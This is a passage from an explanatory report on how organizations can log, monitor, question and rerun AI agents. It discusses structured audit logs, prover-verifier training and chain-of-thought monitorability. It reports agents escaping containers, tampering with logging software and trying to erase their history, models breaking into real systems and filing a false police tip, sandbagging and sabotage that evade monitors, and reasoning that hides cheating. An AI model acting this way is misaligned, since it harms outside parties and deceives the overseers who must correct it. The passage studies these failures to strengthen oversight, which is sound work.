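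A company can also search its old records again with a new question in mind. Anthropic did this in August and found a break-in from January, because it still had the transcript. An intelligence service can do the same with the messages it kept, as Fred Parker did with the Japanese naval intercepts, but not with those it never collected. A later search can therefore recover only what the company chose to record.

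Mistakes of judgment are harder to correct, because a list of runs would not reveal them. METR's analysis agents had the right transcript when they played down the malicious code change, and Anthropic's monitor had the right one when it accepted that the internet was a simulation. Giving such a filter more computing power would only repeat the mistake across more transcripts. People need to read some of the transcripts it has cleared, especially those in which an agent did something drastic and gave a reassuring reason for it.

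Rather than rely on its filters alone, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". It can now test its monitors on invented police tips. It will be harder to show that they would catch misbehavior nobody has thought of yet, and the false tip was itself a kind that Anthropic had not foreseen in its instructions.

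## How much does an organization gain by deciding what its agents record?

An intelligence service has to take records in whatever form its adversary leaves them. Before the Battle of Midway, American codebreakers knew that Japan meant to attack "AF", but they needed a trick to confirm which island it meant. A company that owns its agents can require every record to name its target in full, in the same place and with the same spelling. It can set this requirement before the agents start work and have other software write the records.

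With good records, a company could answer many questions about its agents without anyone reading prose. But the software that agents commonly run on does not yet seem to produce such records, and OpenAI lacked some of them when it needed to reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

### What a good record holds

Suppose again that a company's customer records leak after one agent widens a permission, a second exports a table and a third uploads a file. If the agents only describe their work, they might write "adjusted access so the monthly report can run", "prepared the customer table as requested" and "sent the file to the partner". An investigator who searched two million transcripts for "customer" or "sent" would get far too many results, and nothing in the three reports would link them to one another.

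Now suppose the company's software writes a row for every action.

| No. | Time | Agent | Action | Task given by | Approved by | Caused by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | billing-07 | Opened customer table to report agents | Kaya | Kaya | – |
| 2 | 14:02:41 | billing-07 | Sent message to report-12 | Kaya | – | 1 |
| 3 | 14:05:03 | report-12 | Exported customer table to file F9 | billing-07 | – | 2 |
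| 4 | 14:05:30 | report-12 | Sent message to transfer-03 | billing-07 | – | 3 |
| 5 | 14:09:55 | transfer-03 | Uploaded file F9 to outside address | report-12 | – | 4 |

The investigator can search the database for every upload that went to an outside address without approval and traces back to an export of customer data. The search returns row 5. The last column leads from there back to row 1, and the names in the "task given by" column lead to Kaya, an employee who approved opening the table but not sending it anywhere. The company could run the same search every hour instead of waiting for a customer to complain.

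*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares this to the difference between storing customers' addresses in free-text notes and storing them in separate columns for city, state and zip code. The columns are useful only if their contents are reliable, and each column can go wrong in its own way.

An agent's identifier has to stay the same when the agent restarts, and no other agent should be able to use it. Recording which model the agent ran on also helps. The auditing system in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) stores both the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, because the same name may not always refer to the same underlying model.

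Each handover needs to preserve the information in the "task given by" column. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes attaching a lasting identifier to each grant of authority and recording the chain of delegation when one agent passes work to another. Without that, row 5 would show that transfer-03 uploaded a file, but not on whose behalf.

An approval may cover only some of the items in a request, hold only under a certain condition, or change after the work has begun. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends keeping the latest decision together with its scope. If Kaya's approval of row 1 appeared only as "approved" at the top of the log, a reader might think it covered the upload as well.

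Links between messages and actions are hard to reconstruct afterward. Software can guess at them from timing, for example by assuming that an agent that starts just after another finishes has taken over its work. In a study of 45 real sessions with coding agents, *Soei* (2026) found that detecting handovers by timing caught only about a quarter of the collaboration. It is safer to record the link when the agent sends the message.

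### Who writes the record

A transcript contains both text from the agent and entries from the software around it. The difference matters because an agent that misbehaves or is mistaken may give a misleading account of its own work.

| Record | Who or what writes it | How an agent could distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Report or summary | The agent | Leave out or misdescribe anything |
| Chain of thought | The agent | Leave out a reason or give a false one |
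| Tool call and its result | The software that runs the agent | Hide an action inside a script, or tamper with that software |
| File changes | The operating system | Take control of the machine |
| Network traffic | A network gateway | Encrypt the contents, or use a service the company permits |
| Receipt | The outside service that received the request | Choose a service that issues none |

Tool calls are more trustworthy than reports, but they can be too coarse. *AgentSpy* (2026) points out that the smallest unit in an agent's own record is a single action. If an agent runs a script that opens a file of passwords, the transcript may show only that it ran a script. *AgentSpy* instead records system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file. A fixed rule can then flag a forbidden file as soon as any program opens it, without an AI model interpreting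 what the agent meant.

The agent should not be able to reach the logging software. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* uses a logger that the agent can't see, which records everything the model received before each step and what the model did. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents broke out of their containers, the isolated workspaces where they ran, and replaced part of the software that carried out their tool calls, so a transcript could show one command while another ran. METR found only small tests of this technique, and setting it up left traces in the transcripts. The agents could also edit log files inside their containers, but they correctly concluded that OpenAI's main record was elsewhere.

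*Notarized Agents* (2026) goes further and proposes that the service receiving a request should write the record, so that neither the agent nor the company running it could forge one. Outsiders who do not trust the company would gain most, but a principal could still use the service's records to check the agent's. If a mail provider's record lists 41 emails and the agent's transcript lists 40, someone should look for the email missing from the transcript.

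A true record can also be incomplete. According to *AUDITA* (2026), nothing in current agent telemetry proves that a trace is complete. Numbering the rows, as in the invented log, helps a little, because a jump from row 3 to row 5 shows that a row is missing. But a log that stops at row 3 would look finished unless the software also writes a closing row at the end of each run.

### Gaps in the Hugging Face records

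OpenAI owned the agents, the machines and the logging software, so its records from July 2026 are a good test of how much ownership helps. METR's investigators received transcripts with approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told them it could not feasibly reconstruct the timestamps with the hours and computing power available, so the investigators had to estimate them.

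The agents were also hard to identify because they chose their own names. The agent that started the main message board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task arrived and chose a name that also began with PHASEONE, which helps explain why METR at first mistook the word for a stage in a project. If OpenAI's software had attached an identifier to each message, METR could have resolved the confusion with one query.

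The agents had invented one convention that did help, which was to begin each message with "zz" so that it would sort to the top of the list. The prefix let the investigators pick out the messages from about 20 million items stored in the same place. OpenAI could also find the agents that had used the board simply by searching transcripts for its address followed by "zz".

The investigators had transcripts from the agents behind nearly all the activity on the board, but most were missing a small part of what the agent did, partly because OpenAI's system sometimes reset a container and wiped its recent history. Some transcripts also ended early. Accounting for these gaps, METR thinks it had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

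The agents also communicated in places not designed for messages. The main board was itself a storage area in Artifactory, a service for installing software. Elsewhere in Artifactory, agents put messages in the descriptive fields of stored items, or requested web pages with made-up names, which the service saved. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unsanctioned communication within Artifactory, which METR found plausible but did not check carefully. Some agents bypassed Artifactory and exchanged files through outside services, which METR believes carried a small minority of the traffic.

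If both estimates are right, and the board held 95 percent of the messages sent through Artifactory while the transcripts held 90 percent of the actions behind the board's messages, then the investigators had both the message and the action for roughly 86 percent of the messages sent through Artifactory (0.95 × 0.90). In December 1941, American codebreakers could understand only a small part of each message in Japan's main naval code. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that an owner, even with poor logs, is much better placed than a codebreaker.

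The missing 14 percent may not resemble the rest, though. Containers can reset when something goes wrong, and some agents tried to cause resets to erase part of their history. METR did not see them succeed. Still, a gap in the log is more worrying when it covers something an agent might have tried to hide.

### What common agent software leaves out

Researchers from universities, civil society and industry examined the four most widely used agent frameworks, software kits for building and running agents. They found no lasting agent identities and no record of which people had approved which tasks. These findings come from Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), a summary of an opinion article in MIT Technology Review. AI agents write Le Fil IA's summaries and nobody reads them before publication, so it is a weak source for the details.

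The opinion article compares the situation to a bank that gives a thousand employees access to customers' accounts, changes their badges every day and keeps no record of managers' approvals. In another example, an agent recommends refusing a mortgage and an adviser confirms the refusal. An auditor should be able to tell which agent recommended the refusal and which adviser approved it.

Le Fil IA does not name the four frameworks. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* notes that several well-known frameworks, including LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenAI's Agents SDK, document controls related to approval. Both findings can be true, because a framework may let a developer pause an agent until a person approves without recording who approved.

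Other work supports this. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* compared what different kinds of log can represent. Ordinary company audit logs can record who performed each action, but not the chain of delegation behind it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reviewed 63 public documents about agents, including research papers and engineering notes. Monitoring or traces were clearly present in 37 and partly present in another 23, but a record that an agent called a service does not show who authorized the call or whether anyone checked the result.

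Real logs also have more mundane faults. *Soei* found that tools with a limited history dropped the long sessions, which held half the evidence. More than half of the to-do items involving edits that agents had marked as finished came with no proof that the work was done. The raw logs also routinely contained passwords and other credentials, so a company that collects every log in one place may become an attractive target for thieves.

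### Standards and legal duties

The main technical standard is OpenTelemetry, a set of open conventions for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI represent each agent run, model call and tool use as a "span", or timed step. Spans can nest, so a tool call appears beneath the run that made it. According to AAIF's monitoring guide, *Agent observability what to track first*, a sub-agent can have its own record linked to the run that started it.

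A shared format lets one program read logs from many kinds of agent, but somebody still has to connect the logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that uses the OpenTelemetry standard. Each agent writes its own log, so following one request through the system means joining several logs. Passing an identifier along with the request would make them simpler to join. OpenTelemetry can also carry an identifier for a delegated task, but *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* reports that the standard does not define one, so each company would have to invent its own.

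Security guidance covers some of what is missing. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a 2026 standard from OWASP, a software security nonprofit, that calls for logs of security-critical actions that agents take on their own initiative. The logs should include the approver's identity, the time, the details of the action and the outcome of the decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans that the agent rejected. Under its recommendations, the organization that deploys the agents is responsible for protecting the logs from tampering, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents is responsible for keeping their records consistent.

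The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". *Agentic process evidence* stresses that a separate article requires that people be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. A company could meet the first requirement with logs that nobody reads, but not the second. Forrester's *Agent Control Planes Still Need A Robust Standards Stack* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, and that one of its centers published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorization.

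Common standards matter most when a company's agents work with agents it doesn't control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organization governs every agent from those in which several organizations' agents work together under agreed rules. A company can require its own agents to use the log in the earlier example. If transfer-03 belonged to a supplier, the trail might end at row 4 unless the supplier had agreed to keep compatible records and share them.

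### Failures that nobody foresaw

Someone has to choose the columns before the agents start work, and will naturally choose them with known dangers in mind. The invented log works well for finding unauthorized uploads because its designer was thinking about leaks. It would have helped less with the false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police. A column for the recipient would have let Anthropic list every form its agents had sent to a police department, but only once someone thought to look for them. Software that only watched the agent submit the form could not have filled in a column for whether the statement was true.

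*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) shows both the benefit and the limit of deciding what agents record. The researchers ran an early version of an AI auditing system 220 times on invented company documents, some of which contained planted errors. Their monitors labeled each finding by type and severity instead of describing it in prose. The researchers could then use fixed rules to send 243 serious findings to people and leave 10,210 minor ones to automatic tracking, so people had 43 times fewer findings to review.

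But the monitors could not tell the runs with planted errors from the clean ones, because faults in how the parts of the system fitted together obscured the errors. The monitors found one of those faults in every run, so they were useful for repairing the system. However, a company that looked only at the smaller review queue might have thought it had the planted errors under control too.

Queries can also bring the overload back, because a query is another filter, and a filter for rare events can return mostly false alarms. If agents legitimately send 5,000 customer files to partners each month without individual approval, the query about the leak will return at least 5,000 rows. The company could exclude known partners' addresses, but then it would miss a leak to one of them.

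A company could instead log everything, which recreates the overload only if people have to read it all. It can store full transcripts, keep a structured index of them and open the text only when a query or a random sample selects it. The index need not be large. The prototype in *Soei* removed credentials before storing anything and kept a tamper-evident record about 20 percent the size of the raw logs.

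Full transcripts also let a company correct a bad choice of columns. After an unforeseen failure, it can add a column and have an AI model fill it in for old runs, though the model's mistakes will look as reliable as the other entries. This works only while the company still has the transcripts. The *OTel Report 2026* (2026) from Kovrr, which sells risk-management software, gives six months as the minimum period for keeping logs under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic found the fourth Claude break-in about seven months after it happened, which is longer than that minimum.

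## Can agents be trained to explain themselves in a form people can check?

A log can show that an agent uploaded a file, but usually not why. To learn the reason, a reviewer depends on what the agent wrote, which may be long, muddled or wrong. An intelligence service cannot teach its targets to write more clearly, but whoever trains an AI agent can reward explanations that a busy person can follow and check. This works to a degree in experiments. But it can also make the explanations useless as evidence, because a model may learn to write acceptable ones without behaving any better.

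### Training against a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested the idea at OpenAI on grade-school math problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became good at the problems, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

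The researchers then added a checker. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each is to be correct. Training runs in rounds:

1. The verifier studies a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover practices in a role chosen at random. In the helpful role, it should write a correct solution that convinces the verifier. In the sneaky role, it should write a wrong one that does.
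3. The next round's verifier also studies these solutions, so it learns from the mistakes that fooled the last one.

The reward that worked best depends on *v*, the verifier's score for a solution minus its average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem. The prover receives:

- +*v* if *v* is above zero and the solution fits the role;
- −*v* if *v* is above zero and the solution does not fit the role;
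- −1 if *v* is zero or less.

A helpful prover whose solution scores 0.8 above average therefore gains 0.8 if the solution is right and loses 0.8 if it is wrong. The more convincing a wrong solution is, the more the prover loses. The prover also loses points for a correct solution that the verifier gives a low score, so it has to be clear as well as right.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. The starting model had learned from human-written math. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as that model's and much more often correct. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a "legibility tax".

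The sneaky prover also improved. Its early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while the later ones had subtler flaws that people caught less often. The evidence that people caught fewer of them comes from a pilot study with design faults, so it is weaker than the other findings. The result is still concerning because the helpful and sneaky provers were one model given different instructions, so the training that taught it to explain itself well also taught it to mislead.

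The results also depended on the verifier's size relative to the prover, measured by computing power. The method worked with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size. Training became unstable with a verifier a ten-thousandth of the prover's size. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool from round to round, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

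Grade-school math has an answer key, but there is none for checking whether an agent has given an honest account of a payment to a supplier. A company could get part of one from records that the agent did not write. If an agent's report omits an email that the mail provider recorded, training can penalize the omission without relying on anyone's opinion. But the company can't tell from that record why the agent sent the email. It could therefore use evidence to train agents to report what they did, but would usually have to rely on someone's impression when training them to explain why. Kirchner and colleagues tested neither kind of training, so applying their result here extends it well beyond arithmetic.

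### When the text improves and the conduct does not

Rewarding agents for how convincing they seem is dangerous. Kirchner and colleagues also trained provers that were rewarded only for convincing the verifier, whether or not their answers were right. When the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size, this attack kept succeeding until the fourth round of training. The prover's scores rose while its accuracy fell below 20 percent, so anyone watching only the scores would have seen steady progress. A verifier ten times larger resisted every attack after the initial round, but the researchers tried only a few kinds of attack and had no simple way to test for all of them.

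The temptation to train agents on impressions is strongest in the chain of thought, because models often reveal misbehavior there. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models that exploit flaws in their training or manipulate data often say so explicitly in their reasoning. Citing work by Baker and colleagues, it argues that a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch more misbehavior than one that sees only actions. An owner who finds an agent planning to fake a result may want to train it not to think that way.

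As an invented example, suppose that cheating on a task earns an agent 10 points and honest work earns 6. The owner adds a penalty of 8 points whenever a monitor finds an intention to cheat in the agent's chain of thought.

| What the agent does | Points for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Cheats and does not write about it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

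Under this penalty, an agent does best by cheating without writing about it and worst by cheating openly. Raising the penalty to 80 points would not help, since an agent that writes nothing incriminating is never penalized. The owner would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the agent had stopped cheating. Penalizing the conduct itself, such as altering a test file, would avoid this problem, but only where the owner can detect the conduct without relying on what the agent writes.

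Training can also make a model's reasoning misleading by filling it with excuses. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that a monitor that correctly flagged a violation when shown only the final answer could approve it when also shown the model's reasoning.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains why a model's chain of thought is informative. Training rewards the final answer and lets the model write whatever helps it get there, without penalizing any of its thoughts. An owner who starts penalizing them removes the condition that makes the chain of thought informative. It is safer to read the chain of thought during an investigation but keep it out of the score.

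Even that may not fully protect the reasoning, because other pressures can affect it when no one grades it. OpenAI notes that limiting the length of reasoning gives a model an incentive to reason less in writing. A model may also earn high rewards more easily if it avoids lines of thought that can end in a bad result.

### Reports and intercepts

An agent's final report and its chain of thought are useful for different reasons. The report is for its readers, so the owner can reasonably insist that it be short, complete and easy to check. The chain of thought is more like an intercepted message, which is valuable because it was not written for the person reading it.

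Before the Battle of Midway, the Americans had Midway report a broken water plant in a message they meant the Japanese to intercept. The Japanese then sent a message about the shortage that was meant for other Japanese, which is why it could confirm that Midway was the target. If Japan had known the Americans were reading its code, it could have changed the code or sent something misleading.

An intelligence service tries to keep its successes secret. An owner would find that harder with AI agents, because AI companies publish descriptions of their monitors and later models can learn from them. Knowing about a monitor seems to change how agents behave. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching, according to the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

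Kirchner and colleagues suggest separating the chain of thought from the proof that people check. The model could reason in whatever way worked best and then write a clear argument for its answer. This might also reduce the legibility tax, since the reasoning would no longer have to be readable. An agent in a company could likewise reason freely and act, then write a report that it has been trained to keep accurate and brief.

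Training that changes an agent's reports could also change its reasoning, because the same network writes both. In the math experiment, the helpful prover got worse toward the end of each round, possibly because it shared a network with the sneaky prover. A company that trains its agents' reports should therefore check whether the agents' reasoning has become less informative since training began.

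### Measuring what a monitor can learn

Researchers call this property monitorability. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. It depends on both the monitor and the system, since a better monitor can get more from the same text, and some models write text that reveals less.

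OpenAI built 13 tests of monitorability for its December 2025 study. Some change one thing in a model's situation, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and check whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. The rest check for a property of the result that researchers can measure separately, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

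*Monitoring Monitorability*, the technical paper on this work, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad cases it catches by the share of harmless cases it clears. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One that catches 90 percent of bad cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. If it wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent, its score would rise only to 0.90, even though it would raise 98 percent fewer false alarms. The score is a fair way to compare how much different models reveal, but a poor measure of how much work their monitors would create for reviewers.

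OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every test, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. But monitorability was very low in one test, which measured whether a monitor could spot reasoning aimed at pleasing the user. Two large training runs did little harm to monitorability, but OpenAI warned that much larger ones might do more.

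Two months earlier, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had also reported good results from several leading models in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They measured whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The second measure matters because a tidy explanation may leave out the step that decided the outcome. Their method tests how models reason by default, so it cannot show how readable a model's reasoning would be if the model were trying to hide something.

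### Reasoning that never reaches the page

The outlook had worsened by the middle of 2026. *Loss of Oversight*, a May paper for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. It described the chain of thought as the most informative signal available to monitors, but under significant pressure. Its main conclusion was that oversight depends on features AI systems happen to have now, such as reasoning in readable text, and that many of these would probably erode unless someone intervened. Taylor's own view was that deliberate misbehavior could still usually be caught at the time.

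OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and acknowledged in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and some of its sabotage also went undetected. OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

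The same document reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI regards Astra as better behaved and has other tests that support this. But the number of correct flags depends on how often the monitor detects misbehavior as well as how often it occurs. If each model misbehaved in 100 runs, and the monitor caught 80 percent of Sol's but only 40 percent of Astra's, Astra would also receive half as many flags despite behaving no better. When a company replaces a model, it should measure the detection rate again before treating fewer flags as a sign of better behavior.

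In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties AISI had been tracking were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". One AISI test measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to 凤凰网科技, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

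*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September post on the forum LessWrong, tried to measure the same ability on a wider range of tasks. It estimated how long a task would take a person if the model had a 50% chance of completing it without written reasoning. The estimate for Astra was between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

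Their estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right on 10 of the 37 sets of tasks, which left too few hard ones. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed Astra would fail them all, which lowered their central estimate from two and a half hours to 19 minutes. One reader objected that Astra might well solve some of those tasks, and concluded only that the figure is probably above 8 minutes. Requiring Astra to succeed 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent reduced the central estimate to about a minute and a half.

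A model that can solve a 40-minute math problem without written reasoning can't necessarily do 40 minutes of secret planning either. Astra scored 77 percent on competition math this way, but only 31 percent on sudoku and 15 percent on a similar number puzzle. Planning a theft of customer records may be like the math, like the puzzles, or like neither. Still, the scores show that a model can now do a good deal of thinking without leaving any text for a monitor to read.

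AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, without such instructions.

A monitor can rely on an agent's actions alone, but that is a weaker safeguard. In a test included in the LessWrong post, Astra monitored another agent for sabotage without writing out its own reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 1.5 percent, it caught 99 percent of the sabotage when it could see the agent's chain of thought and actions, and 54 percent when it could see only the actions.

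AISI tested monitors that were given only a model's actions by asking models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. This pre-release version, tested with its safeguards off, refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so about 16 percent of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful where misbehavior is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning.

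The 2025 and 2026 findings do not really conflict, because OpenAI's first study covered older models and its later work agrees with AISI's. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, and that training by reward can give models more control over what they write. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. According to Mills's *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI says it did not intend Astra to write out less of its reasoning. An owner can therefore lose this evidence without choosing to.

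For an AI-run organization, this would mean that the information overseers need is now missing from the record rather than buried in it, as in Kahn's account of Pearl Harbor. Faster filters and more reviewers cannot find information the agent never wrote down.

An owner can recover some of the evidence by using a different model. OpenAI's 2025 study found that a smaller model that reasons at length can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, while being easier to monitor. The smaller model needs more computing and performs slightly worse, a tradeoff OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model in that comparison only once and tested their abilities mainly on math, science and coding, so the tradeoff may differ for other work. A company might accept it for agents that handle passwords or payments, but not for those that summarize meetings. A company that rents its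 models can also make this choice, even though it has no say in how their developer trains them.

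## What can an organization learn by questioning or rerunning its agents?

When the record doesn't show why an agent acted, its owner can ask the agent or many copies of it. The owner can also rerun the agent from an earlier point with one fact changed. An intelligence service can question a defector or a prisoner, but after the first interview the person remembers the questions and may work out which answers the interrogators want.

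Before the 2003 Iraq war, American officials relied on an Iraqi asylum seeker, code-named Curveball, who had told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He later admitted that he had lied. Nobody could rerun his first interview without the hope of asylum to see whether he would have told the same story.

An owner can come close to questioning an AI agent as it was at an earlier point in its task, because most of the information an agent has about its task is in its transcript. A model that receives the first 800 steps of a transcript is in much the same position as the original agent was after 800 steps. The owner can add a question at that point, save the answer and discard the copy, so that the question doesn't appear in the next copy's transcript.

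### Asking at different moments

Anthropic used these methods to reexamine the break-ins that its Claude models had committed during hacking exercises. In July 2026 the company accepted Claude Mythos 5's statements that the public software library it attacked was part of a simulation, but by September the company no longer trusted that explanation.

For the new assessment, Anthropic cut off Mythos 5's transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to uploading a malicious package, up to 88 percent of its answers acknowledged that possibility. By action 250 the share had fallen to about 15 percent, and it was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The share rose to about 40 percent after the software replaced older parts of the transcript with a summary for the second time. An investigator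 who asked only once could have gotten an admission or a denial, depending on when they asked.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13 percent of answers, but in 27 percent when the question described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It backed away from the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56 percent of these cases, and it stopped or scaled back in only 7 percent. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5 percent, then called that figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2 percent or less.

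Such answers cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed, as Anthropic points out, but we can't tell from the contradictions which answers are false. A leading question can also produce an admission. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, said in 75 percent of answers that it had authorization. The researchers then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live systems, and the model conceded every time that it did not. The follow-up question almost gave away the answer, so the concession may show only that the model could see the problem once someone described it.

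Fresh copies of an agent can provide a better comparison. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action by itself, the copies judged 79 percent of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly recognized such signs in only three cases, or 1 percent of its actions. It described 72 percent of the results as part of the simulation and did not address whether the system was real in the other 27 percent.

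The gap somewhat exaggerates the model's bias, because the copies had to consider whether the system was real and the original didn't have to. But of the results on which the original did take a position, it called fewer than 2 percent real. The model could recognize the evidence, but something about the run made it less likely to do so. A human witness could not review the same evidence hundreds of times, each time with no memory of the case.

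### Changing one fact

Reruns could correct the July account because they tested it without relying on the model's own statements. If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought its targets were simulated, stronger evidence that they were real should have made it stop. Asking the model whether it would stop produces only another statement. Anthropic asked the unreleased research model behind the third break-in whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but then continued in 210 of those 225, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by choosing a narrower action.

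The researchers therefore edited the transcripts and let the models carry on from there. They did this for Mythos 5 just before it committed to the malicious package, and for Opus 4.7 during its attack on the real company.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Reruns in which it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
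| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

The signs that the internet was real raised the share of reruns in which Mythos 5 said the target might be real from about 11 percent to 88 percent, but it attacked about as often as before. In one rerun it wrote that the library looked real or like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". Its stated belief in a simulation therefore does not fully explain the attack. Belief still mattered, since a plain statement that the internet was real stopped the original plan, though in 22 percent of those reruns the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

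Opus 4.7's break-in needed a different explanation. The model had already recognized that the company was real, and further proof did not change its behavior, but telling it that it lacked permission did. A company that assumed both models had mistaken a real target for a fake one would have fixed the wrong problem in Opus 4.7.

Reruns can also show that a good outcome was lucky. The research model recognized that it was inside a real company's systems and stopped. In July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, because the model was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic restarted it from the same point and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5 percent of reruns. The original transcript could not have shown this, because it recorded only one of the things the model might have done.

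The model had a low chance of stopping within ten actions, but it might have stopped later. If each further stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions about 43 percent of the time (1 − 0.945^10 ≈ 0.43). If its decisions were closely linked, so that a copy that continued once would nearly always continue again, the attack might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

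The same technique can test fixes. After the exercise software shut down the research model's assigned target, the model had looked for another. When Anthropic changed the instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns every time. An owner could easily give its agents that option. Reminders of the rules worked less well. A message telling Mythos 5 to touch only the systems named in its task stopped it 90 percent of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier. A rule that appears only at the start of a long run may therefore have little effect by the end.

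These experiments also have weaknesses. The edited evidence was artificial, another Claude model simulated the outside systems in longer reruns, and AI graders classified most of the results. A model that starts in the middle of a transcript may also simply continue the misconduct already in it. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages, because a grader that is too strict or too lenient should affect both conditions similarly.

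Anthropic also says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than reruns, because researchers have more experience interpreting that kind of evidence. But that experience did not prevent the mistake in July. The two kinds of evidence work best together. An organization can use a model's explanation to choose which fact to change, then rerun the model to see whether the change makes a difference.

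### Reenacting the incident

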